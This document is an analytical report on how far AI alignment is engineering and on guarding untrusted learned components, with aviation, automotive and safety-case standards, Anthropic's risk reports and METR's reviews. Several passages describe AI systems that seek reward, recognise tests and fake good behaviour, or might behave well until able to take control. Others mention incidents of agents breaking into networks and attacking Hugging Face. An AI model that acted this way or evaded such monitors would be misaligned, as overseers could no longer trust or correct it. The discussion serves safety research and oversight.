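### How much of this is engineering yet?

One view is that shaping a model's aims is becoming ordinary engineering. Developers choose a failure they can measure, change the data or rewards, train again and check the result. Chen and colleagues think it may soon be practical to automate this work for well-understood failures. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found that they then did better on a broad range of alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results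 on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their training data was not good enough and newer models had less room to improve.

Anthropic's investigation of its four incidents both supports and weakens this view. The company found that adding more alignment tasks to training reduced biased reasoning. But Anthropic, which calls the field "unsettled science", could not find a single root cause of that reasoning, even with access to the models and their training data. Its audits before release had also not indicated misalignment that severe.

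The philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds that controlling AI motivations is possible, but that the methods are immature. Unlike people who would abandon alignment and rely on external checks, he thinks developers should try to get the motivations right. His 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* addresses the problem that developers can safely test a model only in situations where it couldn't do great harm, but need it to behave well in situations where it could. He proposes that they first get the model to follow instructions in the safe situations and make sure it isn't faking its good behaviour there. They would then study how behaviour carries over to new situations until they could predict it in the dangerous ones, and give instructions that rule out harmful behaviour.

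The evidence fits Carlsmith's view fairly well. Developers have made progress on behaviour in safe cases, as the ten repaired failures show. They are much less able to tell whether good behaviour is faked, because models recognise tests and a reward-seeker can pass them. Researchers have barely begun to study how behaviour carries over. They could explain the CoinRun program after the fact, but they can't yet say why o3 became more reward-seeking and Olmo 3 did not.

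Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the field has no adequate theory and will not get one in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. They say training selects for behaviour, and the aims a system acquires may differ from what its developers intended once it has new options. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced people who use contraception. They also argue that developers would get no second attempt with a system more capable than humanity, and they want governments to halt the development of such a system.

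The mechanism Yudkowsky and Soares describe is real, since CoinRun and the o3 experiment are both examples. The evidence gives less support to their confidence about the outcome. Some alignment training carries over to unseen tests and larger models, and Anthropic found no private goals behind its incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that none of these systems was in a position to take control, and that a system with other aims would have good reason to behave well until it was. No experiment on weaker models can fully rule this out, so their forecast is very hard to test before a system could take control.

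Researchers can test the claim that there is no theory by predicting which aims a model will acquire from the rewards and data of a planned training run, publishing the prediction, and then training the model. Van der Weij and co-authors take a step in this direction by making predictions that an experiment could contradict. Correct predictions for frontier models, including ones that recognise when they are being tested, would be much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares than a good score on today's alignment tests.

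## Can a safe system be built around a component nobody can vouch for?

Two engineers of dependable systems, Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International, propose treating the learned component as untrusted and surrounding it with simpler parts that keep its failures from doing harm. They would not wait for a theory that predicts a model's aims. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and urge developers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and to use AI safely instead.

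Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can yet understand a trained network as well as engineers understand aircraft software, so they rely on fault tolerance instead of trying to avoid faults. Car makers and others had earlier done the same with bought-in software of "uncertain pedigree", building checks around it when they used it in critical systems.

Other researchers try to build confidence in the model itself through careful training, tuning and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see a range between the two approaches, depending on how much a safety case relies on the model behaving well. At their end, it doesn't rely on this at all, so the case has to hold even if the model's output is nonsense.

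### How a guard takes over

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design, which has three parts. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command. A monitor checks whether the command would keep the system inside a safe envelope. If it would not, a simple backup controller takes over or corrects the command. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The version that switches completely from one controller to the other is called the Simplex architecture.

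The safe envelope leaves out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to work out whether the backup could still rescue the system after the proposed command. For a robot arm, a formula for stopping distance gives the answer. For an aircraft there may be no such formula, so the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. If *h* is the distance from a limit, such as a minimum altitude, then

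margin = the smallest value of *h* at any point in the simulated manoeuvre

The manoeuvre must also end in a state the aircraft can keep up indefinitely, such as level flight. As long as the margin is above zero, the aircraft can still escape danger.

This check doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. Only the monitor and the backup need strong assurance, and assuring them gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. Engineers can also retrain the controller without verifying the monitor or the backup again.

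*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup while the system runs, so nobody has to verify it in advance. The backup can then be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 jets without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

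### Guards on fighter jets

Real F-16s have carried a guard called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

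Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Before it entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. By the 3/*p* formula for testing, that record alone supports a failure rate below about one in 560. Engineers can justifiably be more confident because they understand the whole mechanism, which performs one standard manoeuvre.

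A newer guard intervenes gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their guard mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, where *λ* = *e*^(−*β* × margin)

*λ* is almost zero far from any limit, and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks to zero, *λ* rises to one and the backup takes over completely. The constant *β* sets how close to the limit the aircraft gets before the guard has a noticeable effect.

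Over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the guard completed all 14 tests. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because the guard's simplified model did not capture how the real controls respond. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them. A firmer guard would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control.

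Both systems guarded a human pilot. The mathematics is the same for a neural network, but a guard might have to intervene far more often for a network than for a trained pilot. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration by the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace in which a network planned how a test aircraft should avoid another one. A monitor predicted both flight paths and chose between the network's plan and a backup plan. The team also tested the guard with a deliberately defective network, but the paper gives no success rates. It also reports a separate analysis in which a verifier found that a collision-avoidance network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, the kind of unexpected failure a guard is meant to catch.

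### From perception to everything

How much assurance a guard can give depends on how much of the system is AI. Bloomfield and Rushby use four rough levels of assurance, which correspond to failure rates of about one in a thousand (weak), a million (modest), a billion (strong) and a trillion (exceptional). They say that matching these levels to particular risks is speculative. The table applies their reasoning to systems that contain increasing amounts of AI.

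| What the AI does | Available guard | Assurance they think possible |
|---|---|---|
| Flies a drone that must stay in a fixed block of airspace | Conventional navigation with an override | Strong |
| Perceives the road and drives a car | Simple emergency braking, plus learned checks | Strong for dangers the simple guard can detect, weak to modest for the rest |
| Performs one task, such as assessing loans | Checks on the output, a second AI system or a human reviewer | Usually modest at best |
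| Does nearly everything, as a general-purpose language model | General rules, applied by another AI system | Weak |
| Outperforms people at most tasks (a future system) | None they consider feasible | None |

In the third row, engineers still know what the system is for, so they can list its hazards and block what it does not need. For example, a medical adviser does not need to give instructions for making chemical weapons. Engineers can also design checks for the task. A lender could run each loan application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and investigate if the decision changed.

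The hazards of a general-purpose model depend on what people use it for, so nobody knows them in advance. Developers often respond by training safeguards into the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this can help but doubt that anyone can assure the benefit, because the safeguards depend on the same understanding of the situation as the rest of the model, and an error in that understanding affects both.

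### The arithmetic of layers

Where a guard has to use AI, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection, as in a nuclear plant. The normal control system runs the plant efficiently, a second system intervenes if the plant drifts towards danger, and a third shuts it down. Engineers assure the third system most strongly. The second mainly spares the owners frequent shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

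*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the idea to a self-driving car. The main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency brake cannot distinguish a box from a concrete block, so it would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. A middle layer, which also uses machine learning, could detect an unidentified obstruction earlier and change lanes. Weak assurance is enough for the middle layer because it only has to make emergency braking rare.

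It is tempting to claim more for layers by multiplying their failure rates, so that two checks with a miss rate of one in a thousand become a pair with a rate of one in a million. That works only if their misses are independent. Suppose instead that they share a fraction *s* of their misses, and each check misses a proportion *p* of cases. The rate at which both miss is then roughly

*s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)²

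If the two checks share a tenth of their misses, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The pair's miss rate is then about a hundred times the result of simple multiplication. A third check with the same shared misses would hardly help, because it would reduce only the second term. To get the first term down to one in a million, the two checks could share only one miss in a thousand. The one-tenth figure is an illustration, and the figure for a real pair is usually unknown.

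Checks can miss the same cases without sharing a fault. If 1% of street scenes are hard to interpret, and each check misses a tenth of those and none of the others, then each check misses one scene in a thousand. Even if two checks fail independently within the hard scenes, one scene in 10,000 will get past both (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened in the Cruise crash.

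Engineers could measure the joint failure rate directly, but they would need millions of test cases to support a claimed rate of one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that no feasible method can confirm full independence, though tests can justify modest confidence in it.

An example from Philip Koopman shows why fixing failures one by one may not be enough. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen practically every fault in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Repairing everything they had seen would leave the first system almost free of serious faults but make the second hardly any safer.

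### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of results, from 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when their companies and designs differed.

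This matters when one model checks another by answering the same question and raising an alarm if the answers differ. Such a checker misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer. Suppose the checker is wrong in half the cases where the first model is wrong. If their answers match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the checker misses 30% of the first model's errors. If they match in 33% of those cases, it misses about 17%. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

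A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A system that stopped whenever any model disagreed would therefore seldom give a wrong answer, but it would stop very often. That could suit a machine that can stop safely and has plenty of time.

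Failures shared by every model are rarer but more striking. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If each model independently had a 70% chance of getting each question wrong, we would expect about 0.02 such questions. Some of the 160 questions were flawed, so not every shared failure was a fault in the models.

These results come from exams, whose writers choose tempting wrong answers, and from models that learned from much the same text. A radar and a camera measure different physical things, so they may share fewer mistakes. Engineers still should not assume that they can multiply the two sensors' failure rates, but they have more reason to hope for some independence than a company that uses one chatbot to check another.

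### Where guards run out

A drone's guard can get the drone's position from conventional navigation, but a car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, and software generally needs machine learning to find them. Even several kinds of sensor may not solve the problem. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

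Emergency braking can use a simple radar instead of learned perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is feasible for it in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But it may brake suddenly when it doesn't need to, which may cause a crash from behind. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at intersections. They suggest giving a car several simple guards, one for each set of conditions, and a selector to switch between them. The selector would probably use machine learning too, though its task would be much easier than driving.

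A general-purpose assistant poses a harder problem because nobody can write down its safe envelope. An aircraft's minimum altitude is a number, but whether a reply is safe depends on who is asking and why. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that rewrites text, whose guard cannot distinguish helping someone who is still learning English from helping a student to plagiarise.

An assistant also has no safe default comparable to level flight for an aircraft. Refusing to answer may harm someone who needs urgent advice about an overdose, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new system could leave staff unpaid. The company can make stopping safe by narrowing the job, for example by letting the agent work only on a copy of the payroll until someone approves the result.

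Approval is useful only if someone or something can judge the result. When a model writes a program or a timetable, conventional software can often check it against the requirements. But the software may be unable to assess an original design. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a simulator built for ordinary aircraft might be unable to assess one with different left and right sides. There may be no reliable way to analyze a business or military strategy.

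People are also imperfect safeguards. They tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely, and they can persist in a mistaken belief about what is happening. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland airliner shut down their working engine while several instruments correctly showed that the other one was damaged. The crash killed 47 people. A human reviewer who has misunderstood a situation may reject a model's correct answer.

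### Guards and better models together

Hobbs and colleagues, who advocate guards, say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in a system, not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. If a learned driver gets into danger once in 1,000 hours, and its guard fails in one such case in 1,000, the system will average one accident per million hours. Making the driver get into danger a tenth as often reduces accidents as much as making the guard fail a tenth as often, and it also reduces emergency stops to a tenth.

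Waymo has greatly reduced crashes at intersections. Simple emergency braking does little to prevent these crashes, so most of the reduction probably comes from the car's primary controller, including its learned parts.

The calculation for the learned driver assumes that the guard's failure rate stays the same as the driver improves. That may be wrong if the dangers that remain are also the hardest for the guard to catch. It would certainly be wrong for a model whose learned motivations led it to look for gaps in the guard. A guard's measured failure rate therefore depends partly on what the model is trying to do, so engineers who rely on guards have a good reason to want alignment research to succeed.

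Bloomfield and Rushby's position is more moderate than their slogan. They call improvements to the models "welcome and necessary" but insufficient, and their longer report says both approaches have merit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) offers a way to combine the two by separating a controller's capability from its authority. Developers can make a learned controller as capable as possible, but it has authority to act only while the guard permits. They could then widen that authority as they gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

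### Is highly capable AI still remote?

The advice to stop trying to align models also depends on Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, was remote. They argued that language models have no explicit model of the world, which they considered essential for real intelligence. They also argued that humanity's power comes from cooperation, so people could together outwit an AI system that could not form a team with shared goals. They thought the urgent danger came from "fairly good" AI, only a little more powerful than what already existed.

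The systems of 2026 have weakened both arguments. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated Zero Energy network without human help. To do that, it probably needed an accurate working model of the network, whether or not its developers can find that model inside it. Hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, though their cooperation fell well short of the lasting institutions people build. Developers can no longer safely plan on AGI being a long way off, although neither event shows that AI can do everything people can.

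The incidents of July 2026 also support the case for guards. In AISI's test, a conventional block on outgoing traffic would have protected the real organisations that models acted against, whatever the models were trying to do. But the OpenAI agents were not isolated as intended, so engineers would have to assure the block as carefully as any other guard.

Bloomfield and Rushby's forecast for AGI matters because they don't think anyone can guard it. They suggest resilience instead, which includes watching for early signs of harm, preparing society to adapt and, if necessary, organised resistance. Developers who neglect alignment for now lose little if AGI is decades away, but if it is close, society would have to cope with systems that nobody could guard or had tried to align.

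## What assurance do regulators and AI developers now require?

A company that builds guards around a learned component must still show that the whole system is safe enough to use. An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator, which can ground the aircraft. Frontier AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether their models are safe enough, though outside reviewers have begun to check their reasoning. Regulated industries have kept their old rules and are writing supplements for machine learning. Frontier developers have borrowed the safety case from those industries but have not adopted much of the rest.

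### What the older standards assume

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. Its current edition dates from 2010, and other industries have adapted the standard to their needs. Engineers first decide how much a safety function must reduce risk, which puts it at one of four levels. A function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at the lowest level and less than once in 100 million hours at the highest.

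The standard treats random and systematic failures differently. Relays wear out at random, so engineers can calculate a relay's failure rate from experience with similar relays. Software fails systematically, because a mistake in it causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. For these failures, the standard prescribes methods of design, review and testing that get stricter at each level. A trained model's failures are mostly systematic too, since the same picture usually produces the same mistake. But the prescribed methods are designed to find mistakes in a design written by people, and a trained model's design was not written by anyone.

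A table in IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for fault correction, in which software diagnoses and repairs problems while the system runs, at the upper three safety integrity levels. The entry doesn't cover other uses of AI, although some engineers describe the standard as a ban on AI.

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has been in its second edition since 2018. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often drivers are in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could still keep control. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails. A pedestrian detector that runs as built but misses someone in a dark coat has arguably not malfunctioned, so the standard doesn't cover that hazard.

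DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, has a different gap. At its strictest level, engineers must trace every requirement to code and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the engines are idling. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true. If the tests never exercise some part of the program, either a test is missing or the code has no purpose.

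The program that runs a neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds. It has few branches, so a handful of inputs can execute all of its code. A network with random weights could therefore pass a code coverage test as easily as a trained one.

A network would not get a certificate by itself either, however well it scored. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards depend on where the software is and what it controls.

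### Supplements for cars and machinery

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. These arise when a system has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Leveson's chemical reactor would have fitted the first case, since no component in it failed.

Engineers working to ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazards with simulations and long test drives, then argue that few enough remain. For example, if testers discover that a detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, engineers can start reducing that hazard.

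UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles. Philip Koopman led the drafting of the first edition, published in 2020, and the third followed in 2023. Developers must write a safety case rather than meet a pass mark for crashes or test mileage. The standard contains long lists of topics, and developers must address each one or explain why they can leave it out. They also choose measurements that would show if an assumption in the case had become false. If the case depends on cars keeping 1.5 metres away from cyclists, for example, the company could count how often its cars come closer, and keep counting after release.

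ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Its main addition is a controlled life cycle for data. If a detector has to find wheelchair users at 50 metres, for example, engineers also set a requirement for the wheelchairs in the dataset. They then analyse how a gap in the data or a wrong label could lead to a collision. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional, and ISO must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

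ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers AI in safety functions generally. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class and could cover the second with additional methods, but no known methods would be enough for the third. A small decision tree that an engineer can read might belong in the first class, while a neural network that processes camera images would belong in the second at best, and probably in the third. A separate scale describes the degree to which safety depends on the AI, from a component that makes safety decisions by itself to one that cannot affect safety.

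TR 5469 also discusses reward hacking, so the functional-safety literature includes at least some discussion of the aims that systems learn. But TR 5469 is a technical report and only offers advice. ISO and IEC are replacing it with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose first part contains requirements.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the work of justifying confidence in a trained component "learning assurance". Its process turns the V-model into a W by adding a second V for data and training. Engineers verify the model after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware, because rounding the model's numbers to fit a smaller processor can change its outputs.

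EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and opened consultation on its first formal rule proposal in November 2025. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, that manufacturers could use to satisfy regulators. The first version covers models that developers train with supervised learning and then freeze, so that the model used in flight is the one engineers verified.

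| Document | Status | Example of what it asks about data or training |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Full standard since 2022 | Keep validation data separate from training data |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Argue that the training and test data are acceptable for the conditions of use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Provisional specification since December 2024 | Write safety requirements for the dataset and analyse how its errors could cause harm |
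| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advisory report since January 2024; its successor was still a draft in 2025 | Consider how conditions may drift away from the training data |
| EASA learning assurance | Guidance since 2021, second issue in 2024; formal proposal in November 2025 | Record where data came from and check that it represents the operational design domain |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | Trace data requirements back to what the component has to do |

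Under all these documents, engineers look for hazards and write safety requirements as they did before machine learning. The new rules mostly concern the stage where training has replaced programming. They make it much harder for a company to train a safety component on whatever data it happens to have.

But a company could record the origin of every photograph in its dataset and still produce a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred. The documents also work best for a component that has a known job and stays the same after approval. A general-purpose language model has many uses, and its developer may replace it within months.

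### What frontier developers publish instead

No American or European regulator certifies frontier models the way it certifies airliners. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the methods. Most publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities that would trigger extra precautions, and a system card with test results for each new model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is acceptably low, and these come closest to a safety case.

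*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three elements that a safety case usually has. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's network, because the model failed all 50 exercises in a hacking test. The developer has to explain why a model that fails the exercises would also fail to help at the hospital. It might argue that every exercise is easier than a real break-in, that amateurs have no better tools than the testers had, and that the model performed as well as it could. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If hospital networks turn out to be easier to break into than the exercises,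 the argument fails, even though the test results are still true.

Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but "not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

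The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. The third is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to go wrong, an examination of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Later claims concern the safeguards that would limit the harm if a model were misaligned. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

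How much an alignment test adds to such a case depends on how a misaligned model would have done on it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the people who assess evidence to ask how far it should raise their belief in a claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. Bayes' rule gives the answer as

odds after the test = odds before × *P*(pass | aligned) / *P*(pass | misaligned)

Suppose developers are 90% confident that a model is aligned, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that an aligned model would pass the test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the odds to 85.5 to 1, or about 99% confidence. If a misaligned model would usually recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, the same result raises the odds only to 9.5 to 1, or about 90.5% confidence.

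### METR's reviews

METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but removed nothing.

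Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic included only in the internal version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

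The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as models improve. A car limited to walking pace may be safe with poor brakes, but the same argument would not hold after it was fitted with a bigger engine. If METR is right that Anthropic's case depends on limited capability, Anthropic will need a better case for its next models even if their alignment is no worse.

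METR had reached a similar verdict in May, on a different part of Anthropic's February report. The company had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

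The August report has a new version of that argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR has therefore twice accepted a conclusion while finding the case for it inadequate. A safety case is meant to let a sceptical reader reach the conclusion from the evidence, so both cases failed by that standard, even if the models were safe. An aviation regulator in the same position could withhold a certificate until the manufacturer supplied better evidence, whereas METR could only publish its opinion.

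### Do these documents deserve the name?

Some safety engineers think that frontier developers have copied the format of a safety case without the work that should go into one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Engineers there begin the case when they begin the design, and maintain it until they scrap the plant. Frontier developers have usually written theirs around the decision to release a finished model.

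The critics compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the test confirms only part of that. A through-life case for a language model might start with the decision to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. Before anyone built the model, it might also consider the risks of a design whose written reasoning would be hard to follow. If the argument begins only after training, it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision the company has already made.

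Feakins and colleagues also found weak arguments in the published templates. In one, the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested on test evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. In the hospital example, this would mean going straight from 50 failed exercises to the conclusion that the hospital was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby identify what is missing by listing the steps of conventional safety engineering. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards and write safety requirements. They check that these requirements cover every hazard, and only then specify how the system will work. Finally, they verify the result and assemble the safety case. When Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and government frameworks for frontier AI in 2024, they found mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, followed by adjustments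 to the model. They compared relying on the model to correct itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

They also thought the frameworks' search for hazards was too narrow. The frameworks concentrated on extreme cases, such as malicious people using a very powerful future model, and did not clearly explain that choice. Ordinary harms can also become intolerable when a system repeats them across millions of users. In their view, even the proposals for guaranteed safe AI covered only three of the eight steps and left out the search for hazards.

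Confidence is another omission. A finished case should include both how safe the system is and how likely that assessment is to be right. Anthropic's claims use phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which are hard to combine. Suppose a conclusion depends on five claims, and the developers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts do not overlap, they add up to 25%, so confidence in the conclusion may be only 75%. Readers could easily miss this if each claim were described only as "very likely".

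Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to record each doubt, or "defeater", at the step it would undermine, and then either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For example, the doubt "the model may have recognised the test" would be attached to the step from a good test score to the conclusion that the model is aligned. Anthropic, by contrast, puts its main doubts in a separate limitations section.

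Practice has improved since 2024, so some of this criticism is out of date. Anthropic's August report examines how the company trained its models and describes protections outside them, including isolated test environments, monitoring of the company's own use of the models, and reviews of code changes. These protections are closer to the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

But the same report contains good evidence for the critics. Anthropic uses separate programs to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web describes how these filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026, during 133 million conversations between contractors and the models. Tests of how well the filters worked could not show whether they were switched on for those conversations. A through-life safety case would have needed regular evidence that they were on.

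### Can the older method fit a changing system?

Lee and colleagues reply that the classical method depends on a predictable system. Aircraft engineers specify what a component will do and then build it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. There may be no right answer to test against, so assessors often have to ask whether the model is worse than the people or software it would replace. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may also find that the supplier has suddenly changed it, so the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

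One proposal is to link reusable argument patterns to live test results, so that a change in the model prompts a review of the claims that depend on it. The example used is an AI system that helps a government assess bids for contracts. Such a system has a known purpose, identifiable users and decisions that people can check, so it is an easier case than a general-purpose assistant.

The objection about changing systems is a good argument against a safety case that engineers write once and file away, but Feakins and colleagues reject that kind too. Both sides want developers to update the case throughout a system's life. The objection about unknown uses is stronger, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of it. They say the company that builds a medical adviser or a payroll agent has to do most of the hazard analysis, because the developer of the underlying model does not know the setting.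 They suggest that model developers work through representative uses in detail, which would at least show whether their methods are good enough for those uses.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready for formal safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". She says there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Companies could agree on standards once they knew what worked.

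This is a good reason not to expect a convincing safety case for the alignment of a frontier model soon, but it doesn't justify skipping the parts that engineers already know how to do. These parts require no new science, and they include keeping a list of hazards, assigning each safeguard an owner and checking every day that the filters are on.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

Until recently, outside reviewers saw mainly what a company chose to send them. Early in 2026, METR gained slightly wider access through a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February. METR says its report on the assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, notes wherever a company withheld information that was important to the report's conclusions.

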